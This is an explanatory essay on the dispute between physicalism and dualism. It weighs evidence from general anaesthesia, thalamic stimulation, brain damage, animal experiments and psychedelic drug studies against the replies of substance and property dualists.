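# Evidence for Physicalism about the Mind from Drugs, Brain Stimulation, Brain Damage and Animal Experiments

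## The dispute between physicalism and dualism

Changes to the brain change what people experience. A general anaesthetic ends experience for the length of an operation, a stroke can take away colour vision, and a surgeon's electrode on the surface of the brain can make an awake patient hear music. Philosophers disagree about what follows from such facts. Physicalists hold that minds and all mental states are physical, or that physical things wholly realize them (a term explained below), and count these facts among their best evidence. Dualists hold that the mind, or at least conscious experience, is something in addition to the physical world, and reply that something can depend on the brain without being identical to it. "Conscious experience" here means any state that there is "something it is like" to be in, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, such as seeing red or feeling pain.

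### What physicalists claim

In *A Case for Physicalism about the Human Mind* (2007), a chapter for the website Internet Infidels, the philosopher Andrew Melnyk concedes that the words "mind" and "feeling" never appear in fundamental physics. Neither do "kidney" and "digestion", though, and nobody concludes that kidneys are nonphysical. So he counts a thing as physical if physicists could in principle define its kind in the vocabulary of fundamental physics, or if it belongs to a functional kind and something physical realizes it.

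A functional kind is one whose members only have to do a certain job. A kidney, for example, is anything that can filter blood, whatever it is made of and however it works, and digestion is any process that turns food into usable nutrients. The thing that does the job in a particular case is called the realizer. In a human kidney, the realizer is an enormous arrangement of particles. Melnyk adds that the realizer must do its job solely because of physical laws and, perhaps, other physical conditions, so a kidney that needed a spirit's help to filter blood would not meet this requirement.

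The same approach can in principle cover pain. Melnyk suggests that having an ache in the shoulder might consist in representing damage there, using a different system from the one a person uses to think "my shoulder is damaged". If neurons represent the damage, and do so by physical law, then they realize the ache. Melnyk finds this account promising but does not base his defense of physicalism on it, and many philosophers doubt that any description of what an ache does captures how it feels.

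Identity theorists make the stricter claim that a kind of mental state is the same thing as a kind of brain state, as water is the same thing as H2O. U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart put the theory into its modern form in the 1950s. If pain is a certain kind of human brain state, then an octopus whose nervous system never enters that kind of state never feels pain, which is an awkward consequence for the theory. A realization physicalist can say that the octopus feels pain as long as something physical in it plays the role of pain. Realization neither requires nor rules out identity, and Melnyk's *Realization and the Formulation of Physicalism* leaves open whether a particular headache is identical to the brain event that realizes it.

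A thought experiment of Melnyk's shows what the two versions share. In it, a creator has already made all the neurons, placed them in a suitable physical environment and put the laws of physics into effect. If physicalism is true, the minds already exist and the creator has no more work to do, but if dualism is true, the creator still has to add them.

### Kinds of dualism, and the dependence thesis

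Substance dualists believe that the mind or soul is a non-physical thing distinct from the body. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dualism* (2003, revised 2025), Howard Robinson and Ralph Weir distinguish two traditional senses of "substance": something that can exist by itself, and a single thing that persists through time. Plato, Augustine and Descartes seem to have thought the mind was a substance in both senses. Most substance dualists are also interactionists, who think mind and body act on each other. On their view, light reaching the eye causes the mind to see, and a decision in the mind causes the arm to move. Some interactionists treat the brain as only the tool through which an independent mind perceives and acts, a view called the instrument theory.

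Property dualists think that brains have or produce non-physical properties, namely experiences, but they don't posit souls. Many of them also posit psychophysical laws, which are basic laws of nature, additional to the laws of physics, that tie each experience to a physical state. Robinson and Weir name Frank Jackson, David Chalmers and Jaegwon Kim as the classic defenders. Jackson had adopted materialism (an older name for physicalism) by 2003, and Chalmers has since said he prefers substance dualism to property dualism.

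Epiphenomenalists hold that brain events cause experiences and that experiences have no physical effects. On this view, when someone stubs a toe and cries out, a brain state causes both the cry and the pain, and the pain is a by-product that plays no part in causing the cry. An epiphenomenalist may be a property dualist or a substance dualist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind*, the difference is whether the by-products belong to the body or to some non-physical medium.

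Most of the evidence bears on a claim that Rocco Gennaro and Yonatan Fishman (2015), in *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated*, call the dependence thesis. Put a little more fully than they put it, the thesis is that conscious experience in humans and animals exists only when there is brain activity and varies only when that activity varies. Physicalists about human and animal minds accept it almost automatically. But as Gennaro and Fishman stress, so do property dualists and epiphenomenalists, since a non-physical property that the brain produces will come and go with the brain's activity.

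Substance dualists disagree about the dependence thesis. Those who expect to go on thinking after death have to reject it, because it implies that experience stops when the brain does. They can still grant that the mind depends heavily on the brain during life. A few philosophers posit a single non-physical subject without claiming that it can exist on its own, so they can accept the thesis. Even a large amount of evidence for the thesis therefore counts mainly against the view that minds can work without a brain. Establishing physicalism takes further argument, because property dualists already accept the dependence thesis.

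A modest majority of philosophers favour physicalism. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from its latest survey of professional philosophers in autumn 2020, reports that 51.9% of the 1,733 who answered the question about the mind accept or lean towards physicalism, and 32.1% accept or lean towards non-physicalism. Of the 1,020 who answered a narrower question about consciousness, 33% favoured functionalism (roughly, the view that mental states are defined by what they do), 22% dualism, 13% identity theory and 7.5% panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter in general. Only about 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the exact figures call for some caution. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a 2025 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, where the philosopher Daniel Stoljar calls physicalism "near-universal" in cognitive science and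 philosophy. He may be right about cognitive scientists, whom the survey did not poll.

Laypeople's views are less clear-cut than philosophers'. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) describes a study in which laypeople answered the same questions about consciousness and about digestion. They generally treated digestion as physical, but gave mixed answers about consciousness. Many people, then, do not find Melnyk's comparison between minds and digestive systems natural.

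### Churchland's argument from neural dependence

As early as the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, argued that the mind must be bodily and mortal because wine can confuse it and disease can derange it. In 1747 the French physician La Mettrie made a similar argument from opium, which can put a person to sleep against their will.

Paul Churchland's *Matter and Consciousness* (1984) gives the best-known modern statement of the argument. Churchland treats dualism as a theory that makes predictions, and asks which theory of mind does best on the evidence, judged by explanatory and predictive power, coherence and simplicity. Suppose that reasoning, emotion and consciousness take place in a non-physical mind, which needs the brain only to supply sensory input and carry out its decisions. A drug or a head injury might then blind or paralyse someone by cutting off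 the input or the output, but it should leave the person's reasoning, emotion and consciousness more or less alone. In fact, alcohol and senile decay of the brain impair reasoning, lithium and amphetamine alter mood, and an anaesthetic or a blow to the head can abolish consciousness. These effects are to be expected if reasoning, emotion and consciousness are activities of the brain, but would be very odd if they took place in a non-physical mind.

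Churchland's argument compares how well two theories predict the facts, and it falls short of a proof. Feser (2009), who defends a form of dualism, notes that Churchland admits that none of his arguments against dualism is absolutely conclusive alone. The argument depends mostly on the second supposition, that the mind needs the brain only for input and output. Dualists who think the mind needs the brain for more than this can drop the supposition, and most dualist replies begin there. Property dualists never held it. So the argument as Churchland states it counts directly against only one view, that an independent mind does its own thinking and uses the brain just to perceive and act.

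The facts could have supported dualism. Melnyk imagines physiologists who know that nerves running from the skull control the muscles, and who then open some skulls for the first time and find them empty or full of blood. They would have had to posit a non-physical mind, because nothing physical in the head would have been complex enough to control the muscles.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

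Arguments in this area often slide between four claims of different strength:

1. Mental states and brain states are correlated.
2. Changes in the brain cause changes in the mind.
3. No mental difference ever occurs without a physical difference.
4. Mental states are physical states, by identity or by realization.

Hardly anyone denies that mental states correlate with brain states, and this correlation does little to settle the dispute between physicalism and dualism. Leibniz accepted a perfect correlation but denied that mind and body ever affect each other. He thought God had set them in harmony from the start, like two well-made clocks that keep the same time. Interactionist dualists also accept that physical events cause mental ones, as when a kick in the shin causes pain.

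The second claim does not imply the third. Coffee might improve someone's mood by acting on her brain even if other changes in her mood happened without any change in her brain. To establish the third claim, which philosophers call supervenience, researchers would have to rule out every such case, and no finite set of experiments quite does that. But they can repeatedly fail to find such cases where a dualist has some reason to expect them.

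If the third claim is true, something must still explain the connection between the mental and the physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* distinguishes several possible answers, including the causal laws that happen to hold, metaphysical necessity, constitution and identity. A property dualist can choose the first: under the laws of this world, experience never varies while the brain stays the same, though it could under different laws. A physicalist needs a stronger connection. Physicalists and property dualists can therefore agree on the third claim while disagreeing about the fourth, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle that disagreement.

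If the fourth claim is true, the second needs rewording. A brain state that is identical with a pain does not cause the pain, since nothing causes itself. A drug causes the brain state, and in doing so it causes the pain.

### Interventions, scans and reports

Much of the evidence Melnyk cites comes from brain imaging. When volunteers hear words, read silently or clench a fist, scans show that distinctive regions become especially active. The same holds for activities far removed from sensing and moving, such as doing mental arithmetic, picturing a scene or attending to a part of the body that nobody is touching. Melnyk concludes that for any mental state, some distinctive neural activity *has to be* going on at the same time. Scans cannot establish this, because they show only that the activity did occur. The activity might have been a side effect of the thinking, or both might have had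 a third cause. An interactionist could add that the mind did the sum and caused the brain activity in the process.

An intervention is a change that someone makes to the brain from outside to see what else changes, and it rules out most of these alternatives. The experimenter decides when the change occurs, so the subject's thoughts did not cause it. Gennaro and Fishman cite two methods. In animals, researchers cool a small patch of cortex, the brain's outer layer, until its neurons stop firing. Cooling part of the auditory cortex can disrupt an animal's ability to locate sounds, and the ability returns when the tissue warms up. In humans, a magnetic coil held against the scalp can briefly disturb the tissue beneath it, an effect researchers call a "virtual lesion".

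The two broad kinds of intervention support different conclusions. If silencing or destroying a brain region removes an ability, that is evidence that the ability needed the region. It is weaker evidence that the region produces the ability, because cutting a radio's power cord stops the music even though the cord doesn't produce it. If stimulating a region is followed by an experience, that is evidence that the activity was enough to cause the experience in an otherwise working brain. Neither kind of evidence alone is enough to establish the fourth claim.

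Almost all of this evidence also depends on what subjects say or do. Gennaro and Fishman acknowledge that the animal work reveals a dependence of perception "or at least the behavioral manifestations of perception". A cat cannot describe what it hears, so the experimenter watches which way it turns and infers what it heard. Human reports are more detailed, but they require memory, language and working muscles, and a drug or a lesion can disable any of these while leaving the experience in place. The one exception is a person's own case. Someone who has been drunk knows without another person's testimony that alcohol changes how things seem, although she does need to remember it.

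If epiphenomenalism is true, experiences have no physical effects, so a patient's pain plays no part in making her say "that hurts", and it is unclear why her words should count as evidence of pain. Robinson and Weir raise a version of this problem about other minds in general. Epiphenomenalists can answer that the same brain state causes both the pain and the words, but this assumes that other people's brains produce experiences as one's own does.

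For everyone else, the difficulty is more practical. A patient who lies still and says nothing during surgery may be having no experience, or she may be having one that she cannot report or will not remember when she wakes.

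## General anaesthesia: how drugs remove consciousness and let it return

Anaesthetists make patients unconscious and bring them round again many times a day, but for most of the history of anaesthesia nobody knew how the drugs worked. William Morton publicly demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846. About half a century later, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently noticed that anaesthetics that dissolve better in oil are more potent. This suggested that the drugs soak into the fatty membranes of neurons and disrupt them in some general way. Zeller, Jurd and colleagues (2008) describe problems with this idea in *Inhibitory Ligand-Gated Ion Channels as Substrates for General Anesthetic Actions*. Some substances that dissolve well in oil don't anaesthetize at all, and the mirror-image forms of a single drug can differ in potency. Researchers now think that anaesthetics act on particular proteins,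 mostly ion channels, which let electrically charged atoms in and out of neurons. Experimenters can test this by altering a protein and seeing whether the drug still works.

### From the receptor to the unconscious patient

Propofol, the most common intravenous anaesthetic, acts mainly on the GABA-A receptor, a ring of five protein subunits with a channel through the middle. When GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, binds to the receptor, the channel opens and chloride ions flow into the neuron, making it less likely to fire. Propofol and another anaesthetic, etomidate, bind to a different place on the receptor and make the channel respond more strongly to GABA. At high concentrations they can open the channel without GABA.

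According to a 2025 review, *The Modulatory Effects of Anesthetics and Analgesics on Neurophysiological Monitoring*, propofol strengthens the inhibition of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. It also strengthens inhibition at the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin shell of inhibitory cells around the thalamus. The thalamus, deep in the brain, passes most sensory signals to the cortex and constantly exchanges signals with it. Propofol interrupts that exchange. In *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021) recorded from the cortex and thalamus of macaques while propofol kept them unconscious. Slow waves of about one cycle per second appeared, and neurons fired in short stretches with near silence in between.

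Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, concludes that anaesthesia usually disrupts the coordination of brain activity without silencing the brain as a whole. Neurons may still fire locally and respond to sound or touch while feedback within the cortex and communication between the cortex and thalamus fail. The patient stops answering questions and, at a higher dose, stops moving when the surgeon cuts.

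Ketamine also makes people unresponsive, but at clinical doses it has little effect on GABA-A receptors and instead blocks NMDA receptors, through which the transmitter glutamate excites neurons. The cortex can nevertheless become more excitable. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* (2025) attributes this to ketamine inhibiting the cells that normally restrain excitatory neurons. How far this accounts for the drug's effect on consciousness is unsettled, and *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials* (2025) questions whether the known mechanisms fully explain either drug. Patients sometimes wake from ketamine with nightmarish experiences, which is the main reason anaesthetists do not use it more widely.

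### One altered amino acid

Propofol also binds to many proteins other than the GABA-A receptor. *Are "GABAergic" Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, a January 2026 analysis, reports that in laboratory preparations propofol is more potent at one type of acetylcholine receptor than at the most common GABA-A receptor in the human brain. Such measurements cannot show which protein matters when a patient loses consciousness.

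Jurd, Arras and colleagues (2003), in *General anesthetic actions in vivo strongly attenuated by a point mutation*, engineered mice in which methionine replaced the amino acid asparagine at position 265 of the receptor's beta-3 subunit. Fruit flies have methionine at the matching position in their receptor, which etomidate does not affect. The altered mouse receptor still responds to GABA, but propofol and etomidate no longer boost the response. Changing one amino acid is a more precise test than deleting the whole subunit, because a mouse that lacks one subunit may make more of the others to compensate.

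The experimenters tested two reflexes. A mouse on its back normally turns over, and researchers treat the loss of this righting reflex as a rough sign of unconsciousness. A mouse also pulls its hind leg away from a painful stimulus, and when it stops doing so it will tolerate surgery. Zeller and colleagues report that each group had 6 to 12 mice and that the drugs were injected into a vein. In ordinary mice, both drugs abolished both reflexes. In the mutants, neither drug abolished the leg reflex at the doses tested, and the righting reflex came back much sooner. A dose of etomidate that killed half the ordinary mice killed none of the mutants.

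Other anaesthetics still worked on the mutants. Alphaxalone, a steroid anaesthetic that still acts on the altered receptor, kept mutant and normal mice down for about the same time. Inhaled anaesthetics also worked nearly as well as usual. Liao, Sonner and colleagues report in *β3-containing gamma-aminobutyric acidA receptors are not major targets* that the mutants need only 16% more enflurane and 21% more halothane before the leg reflex disappears.

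This is better evidence about immobility than about consciousness. Anaesthetics suppress the leg reflex largely through the spinal cord, so its survival in the mutants reveals little about what a mouse experiences. The mutants did lose the righting reflex, but for a shorter time, so other receptors must contribute to its loss. Abdulzahir, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Memory, Sedation, and Receptor Kinetics*, also found that mutant mice did worse on a learning task before receiving any drug, so the mutation does more than change their response to anaesthetics. Still, changing a single amino acid makes two anaesthetics far less effective. That would be hard to explain if the drugs acted on the mind by some route other than the brain, though few dualists have ever thought that they did.

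### Rousing monkeys while the drug keeps flowing

In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex* (2020), Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues tried to undo the effect of an anaesthetic without stopping the drug. They kept two macaques under stable isoflurane or propofol for at least two hours, then passed current into the thalamus through a thin probe with 16 contacts. They targeted the central lateral nucleus, a strip of tissue three to four millimetres long that receives input from the arousal system in the brainstem and exchanges signals with frontal and parietal cortex. They scored signs of arousal before, during and after each of 261 blocks of stimulation.

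When the current reached the right place, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, reached out with their forelimbs and reacted more to a toe pinch. When it stopped, these signs of arousal generally disappeared. At 50 hertz, 55 stimulations were effective, with an average arousal score of 4.7, and 171 were ineffective, with an average of 0.8. (A monkey under stable anaesthesia scored 0 or 1.) Stimulation worked better the closer the probe was to the centre of the nucleus, and it had less effect when aimed at neighbouring nuclei. At the effective sites, 50 hertz reliably raised arousal, but 2, 10 and 200 hertz did not. Some neurons in the nucleus fire at around 40 to 50 hertz when a monkey is awake, so the current may have imitated their normal activity.

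Neurons in the thalamic nucleus and in the deep layers of the cortex fired less under both isoflurane and propofol, and in non-REM sleep, than in wakefulness. Effective stimulation raised deep-layer firing in the parietal area again. Since the two drugs act on different molecular targets, Redinbaugh and colleagues suggest that many anaesthetics may disable this loop between thalamus and cortex.

Other groups have found similar effects. Bastos and colleagues reversed propofol's slow-wave pattern by stimulating the thalamus. Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022), in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, used current in the central thalamus to switch arousal on and off in anaesthetized monkeys, and saw activity rise in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. They also played sequences of sounds to test for awareness. *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness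 in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* (February 2026) points out that they never ran this test while stimulating the control site, where current had failed to rouse the monkeys. The best target is also disputed, since Tasserie's stimulation centred on the centromedian nucleus, which Redinbaugh and colleagues had found less effective. A January 2026 follow-up, *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, used scans of macaques under propofol to estimate integrated information, roughly how far the brain's parts work as one system. The estimate fell under the drug and recovered when thalamic stimulation roused the animals.

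The monkeys cannot report what they experienced, if anything, and their waking behaviour does not prove that they experienced something, because patients in a vegetative state also open their eyes.

### Conscious but unresponsive

The opposite error, mistaking a conscious patient for an unconscious one, matters more in an operating theatre. Surgical patients often receive a muscle relaxant with the anaesthetic, so they could not move even if they were awake. In the 1970s Michael Tunstall introduced the isolated forearm technique to get around this problem. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm before giving the relaxant, to keep the drug out of that forearm, and then asks the patient to squeeze a hand.

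Some patients under general anaesthesia respond to commands by moving a hand kept free of the muscle relaxant. The review *General Anesthesia* (2019) gives a rate of 5% just after the breathing tube is inserted and a higher rate among younger patients. The researchers who measured the 5% rate considered it conservative. Few of these patients remember anything afterwards. What they experience at the time is less clear. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025) emphasizes that they do not move the free hand spontaneously to alert anyone, though one would expect a fully alert person in the middle of an operation to try.

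Brain injury can produce a similar mismatch for months or years. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a woman in a vegetative state while asking her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her house. Each request produced activity in the same regions as in healthy volunteers, though she made no outward response. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported that 60 of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands did respond on a brain scan or electrical recording.

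Memory can also fail independently of consciousness. Mice that lack the receptor's alpha-5 subunit lose the righting reflex under etomidate for as long as other mice do, but the drug does not prevent them from forming memories. So, at least in mice, etomidate causes amnesia and unconsciousness through different receptors.

Researchers would therefore like a measure that needs neither movement nor memory. The best known is the perturbational complexity index. The experimenter holds a magnetic coil against the scalp, as for a virtual lesion, but delivers a pulse to see how the brain responds. Electrodes on the head record the response for about 300 milliseconds. Software estimates which parts of the cortex responded and when, and stores this as a grid of ones and zeros. An algorithm like those used for zip files then compresses the grid, which shrinks less the more varied its pattern is. The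 index is the compressed size after scaling.

A brain can score low on the index in two ways. Under propofol, the pulse sets off a small response that stays near the coil. Under xenon, an anaesthetic gas, the response is large and widespread, but it is a stereotyped slow wave. Only a response that is both widespread and varied scores high. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review by an international expert group, gives a range of 0.44 to 0.67 for people who are awake, and averages of 0.28 under the sedative midazolam and 0.23 under both propofol and xenon. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* gives ranges of 0.19 to 0.31 for brain-injured patients in the vegetative state and 0.32 to 0.49 for those in the minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness.

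Ketamine is a useful test because it can leave people unresponsive but conscious. Sarasso and colleagues anaesthetized eighteen volunteers, six each with propofol, xenon or ketamine, and asked them on waking what they had experienced. The 2026 review *Dreaming during anaesthesia* reports that nobody given propofol or xenon described a dream, though one person given xenon had a vague impression from just before waking. All six people given ketamine reported a dream, and their index had stayed about as high as when they were awake. All eighteen volunteers had been unresponsive, so the index matched their reports better than their behaviour did.

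The sample was only eighteen people, though, and the comparison still relies on what they remembered. If a volunteer dreamed under propofol but the drug erased the memory, they would have reported nothing.

### The mind as operator

If anaesthetics can erase the memory of experiences, one kind of dualist could argue that anaesthesia doesn't affect the mind at all. In 1641 the philosopher Pierre Gassendi objected to Descartes that the mind seems to grow, weaken and become confused along with the body. Descartes answered that infancy and drunkenness show only that the mind uses the body as its instrument while the two are joined. A craftsman works badly with a faulty tool, but his skill doesn't come from the tool. A modern version of this view compares the brain to a television set, in which damage spoils the picture but doesn't change the broadcast signal.

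Peter van Inwagen, himself a Christian, attacks this picture in his textbook *Metaphysics*, in a passage that Triablogue's *Dualism and model airplanes* (2018) quotes at length. Alfred is flying a model aeroplane by remote control when a hailstone hits it. The plane may fly badly and Alfred may lose control of it, but he is unharmed. Van Inwagen argues that if dualism were true, a person would be related to his body as Alfred is to the plane. If Alfred were hit at the base of the skull, he should then feel a sharp pain and notice his body falling and no longer obeying him. As his sensations faded, he should find himself "floating in darkness", fully conscious and free to wonder how long this will last. In fact, the blow knocks him out. Van Inwagen makes the same point about alcohol, as Churchland did.

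Olson (2021), in *The Dualist Project and the Remote-Control Objection*, restates the argument with general anaesthesia in place of the blow. A soul has no parts to displace and no chemistry to alter, so a drug could at most interrupt the soul's communication with the brain, and thinking should continue. Olson says this objection would worry him most if he were a dualist, and he is surprised that dualists so rarely answer it directly.

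One reply in the Triablogue post is that people sometimes are conscious in isolation from their bodies, as in near-death experiences, whose evidential value is a separate question. Another is that the comparison with remote control is too superficial, and that a soul in a body is more like someone born into a virtual reality, who has no awareness apart from the simulation unless something destroys the simulator. This analogy may explain why the body shapes so much of an embodied mind's character, but it doesn't explain unconsciousness, because a person whose headset goes dark is still awake.

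Descartes's view allows a better reply. He held that the mind never stops thinking, and that people forget their thoughts in the womb or in deep sleep because remembering requires traces in the brain. An anaesthetized patient might then be conscious but cut off from her body, as van Inwagen says dualism predicts, and have no memory of it. Van Inwagen can say only that nobody *remembers* being in this state. The reply is less far-fetched than it sounds, because the mouse experiments show that some anaesthetics block memory. The isolated forearm test cannot refute it, because a mind cut off from its body could not squeeze a hand.

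The instrument theory might explain propofol's effects as forgetting, but alcohol is harder to explain this way. Someone moderately drunk usually remembers that her thoughts were slow and confused, so she has not forgotten a period of clear thinking. Gennaro and Fishman make the same point about drugs and brain damage in general. They add that dualists are poorly placed to dismiss it, because much of the case for dualism rests on how the mind seems from the inside, and from the inside, drink seems to affect thinking itself. C. D. Broad had made a related objection based on lost memories and altered characters.

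### Swinburne's light bulb

Richard Swinburne, probably the best-known living substance dualist, holds that during life the soul functions only while it is connected to a working brain. In *The Evolution of the Soul* he compares the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket. The bulb shines only while the socket works and the current is on. Olson calls this view "electric dualism". It predicts as firmly as physicalism does that propofol will abolish consciousness, so the effects of anaesthetics do not count against it as they do against the instrument theory.

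The comparison makes it harder to defend life after death, which for many people is the reason to believe in souls. If a minor blow to the head can stop the soul's activity, the total destruction of the brain should stop it as well. Olson says that expecting the soul to work after death is like expecting a bulb that went out when its battery ran down to light up again after someone burns the battery. Swinburne replies that the soul needs the brain only because of laws of nature that could have been different. After death those laws might no longer apply, or God might supply whatever the brain used to supply. This is consistent, but it means that souls are not naturally immortal, and that how minds work in living people gives no reason to expect them to work after death.

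Electric dualism also raises the question of why brain activity, if it is enough to cause thinking, causes it in the soul and not in the brain. Olson argues that dualists need a reason to deny that brains think, on top of their reasons for believing in souls. An electric dualist cannot use Leibniz's argument that it is inconceivable for a physical mechanism to produce a thought, because she believes that a physical mechanism produces thoughts in the soul.

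Olson then sketches a version of dualism that would avoid the question. On this view, the person made up of brain and soul does the thinking. Neither part thinks, but each contributes something, as two singers contribute to a duet. Anaesthesia stops the brain's contribution, so the thinking stops. The soul would have no mental life of its own, and nobody can describe what it contributes. Olson knows of no one who has defended the view.

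In *Response to Essays on Are We Bodies or Souls?*, Swinburne (2021) replies that he sees no reason to expect the soul's other activities to continue when the brain fails. On his account, the body keeps the soul in existence throughout life, along with its beliefs and desires. This account needs an addition to fit the facts of anaesthesia. The soul of a patient under propofol presumably still exists, since she wakes as the same person with the same beliefs, but it is not conscious. The brain must therefore make the soul conscious from moment to moment, as well as keep it in existence.

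Swinburne argues that brains don't think. He says we can conceive of any thinking being continuing to think after its body is destroyed, and concludes that every thinking being must have a soul as its essential part. Whether this follows depends on how much we can learn about a thing's nature from what we can conceive, and experiments with anaesthetics don't bear on that question.

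## Psychedelic drugs and the theory that the brain filters consciousness

Unlike anaesthetics, which remove experience, LSD and psilocybin, the main psychoactive compound in magic mushrooms, transform it. People who take them often describe the result as more vivid and meaningful than ordinary waking life. They may see moving patterns or whole scenes, lose track of time, or feel that the boundary between themselves and the world has dissolved. Since a small amount of a chemical is enough to cause these changes, they seem to be further evidence that experience depends on the brain. But some philosophers argue that brain activity falls under these drugs while experience grows richer, and that this is what we would expect if the brain normally limits consciousness.

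### One receptor and a drug that blocks it

The body quickly converts psilocybin into psilocin, which closely resembles the transmitter serotonin in structure. Psilocin and LSD both bind to several kinds of serotonin receptor, and LSD also binds to receptors for dopamine, adrenaline and histamine. The serotonin 2A receptor, which is plentiful in the cortex, seems to matter most for experience. When a drug activates this receptor, it sets off chemical signals inside the neuron, rather than opening a channel as the GABA-A receptor does, and these signals make many pyramidal cells easier to excite.

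Ketanserin, a blood-pressure drug, occupies the 2A receptor without activating it. If psychedelics work through that receptor, ketanserin should prevent their effects. A team in Zurich reported the first test of this in humans in 1998. Fifteen healthy volunteers, in three groups of five, took psilocybin after a placebo on some days and after a blocking drug on others, and rated their perception, mood and sense of self. Twenty milligrams of ketanserin cut the scores by roughly 50 to 70%. Forty milligrams abolished the effects in four of five people, and the fifth still noticed slight distortions of time and space. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, did not change the hallucinations, but it halved the ratings of bliss and more than doubled those of dread and disordered thinking. The team then gave ten more people the higher dose of ketanserin, which reduced their scores by 87 to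 96%.

LSD gives a similar result. Preller, Burt and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states*, tested 24 people on three days: once with LSD, once with ketanserin followed by LSD, and once with placebos only. LSD alone raised scores on nine of eleven scales. When the volunteers took ketanserin first, their scores did not differ from placebo on any scale, and the researchers had already reported a complete block in 2017. The brain scans showed ketanserin cancelling LSD's effects only after the researchers subtracted the average signal of the whole brain, a disputed step meant to remove traces of breathing and movement.

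Ketanserin can also shorten an experience that has already begun. Becker, Klaiber and colleagues (2022), in *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD*, gave 24 volunteers LSD and, an hour later, either ketanserin or a placebo. The experience lasted 8.5 hours on average with the placebo and 3.5 hours with ketanserin. Four hours after taking LSD, people rated the strength of the drug at 80 out of 100 with the placebo and 9 with ketanserin, although blood levels of LSD were the same. Ketanserin did not significantly lower scores for mystical experience, perhaps because it was given too late to lower the peak. According to *Trip killers*, a March 2026 review, ketanserin taken beforehand also prevents the effects of mescaline.

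Ketanserin also blocks some adrenaline and histamine receptors, so these experiments alone don't quite show that the 2A receptor is responsible, but imaging strengthens the case. Madsen, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *Psychedelic effects of psilocybin correlate with serotonin 2A receptor occupancy*, injected eight volunteers with a radioactive tracer that binds to the receptor. They then gave each volunteer between 3 and 30 milligrams of psilocybin, without revealing the dose, and scanned them again. Psilocin competes with the tracer for the same receptors, so the fall in the tracer's binding shows what share of the receptors psilocin occupies. In the first scan after the drug, that share ranged from 43 to 72%. The volunteers rated the intensity of the experience from 0 to 10 every 20 minutes, and a simple curve relating these ratings to occupancy accounted for 81% of the variation in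 the ratings.

Eight people is a small sample, and occupancy figures differ between laboratories. *Human Cortical Serotonin 2A Receptor Occupancy by Psilocybin* gives an average of only 39.5% for four volunteers on about 10 milligrams, though with a different tracer. Still, the more of these receptors the drug occupies, the stranger the world seems, and blocking them removes the effect.

### Is the brain quieter?

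In a study published in 2012, Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues in Britain injected 15 volunteers with 2 milligrams of psilocybin in a scanner that measures blood flow. *The entropic brain*, a 2014 paper from the same team, reports that blood flow fell in parts of the brain and rose in none. Many people found this surprising. Blood flow fell in the thalamus, the putamen (a structure deep in the brain) and the association cortex, which combines information from many sources. The affected areas included parts of the default mode network, a set of regions that are most active when people are left to their own thoughts. A second group of 15, scanned with a different method, gave similar results.

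Other methods have given different results. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*, a 2018 review, notes that early studies with radioactive tracers found increased activity in the frontal cortex after psilocybin and mescaline. It suggests that the results may differ because tracer scans average over a much longer period. *Psilocybin-induced changes in cerebral blood flow*, from 2023, reports that blood flow relative to the rest of the brain rose in some regions, including the hippocampus, and fell in others. Changes in blood flow are also hard to interpret with psilocybin, because blood vessels have 2A receptors and activating them can narrow the vessels. It is unclear how much of the 2012 result this effect explains.

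Siegel, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain*, measured how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. They scanned seven people about 18 times each over several weeks. One could not tolerate the scanner while on psilocybin, so the analysis covered six. One of the volunteers was also an author. Each took 25 milligrams of psilocybin on one occasion and methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, on another. If the ordinary day-to-day change in a person's pattern of activity across regions counts as 1, the change was 1.10 under methylphenidate and 3.52 under psilocybin. The typical difference between two people was 3.53.

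Much of this change came from a loss of synchrony. Activity in regions that normally rise and fall together did so less, and networks that are normally active at different times became less distinct. The more a session changed the brain's connections, the higher the volunteer scored it for mystical experience, with an r² of 0.81 across 16 sessions. Six of those sessions used methylphenidate, which would tend to produce low values on both measures, so the correlation is probably stronger than it would be for psilocybin alone. The loss of synchrony was smaller when the volunteers had to judge whether a picture matched a spoken phrase.

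Desynchrony among neurons may explain why psilocybin raises the brain's glucose consumption while weakening its electrical rhythms. A distant microphone easily picks up the pulse of a crowd clapping in time, but the pulse disappears if everyone claps just as hard out of time. Siegel and colleagues cite recordings from groups of neurons that are consistent with this explanation. In these recordings, psychedelics desynchronize cells that usually fire together, without uniformly raising or lowering the firing of pyramidal cells.

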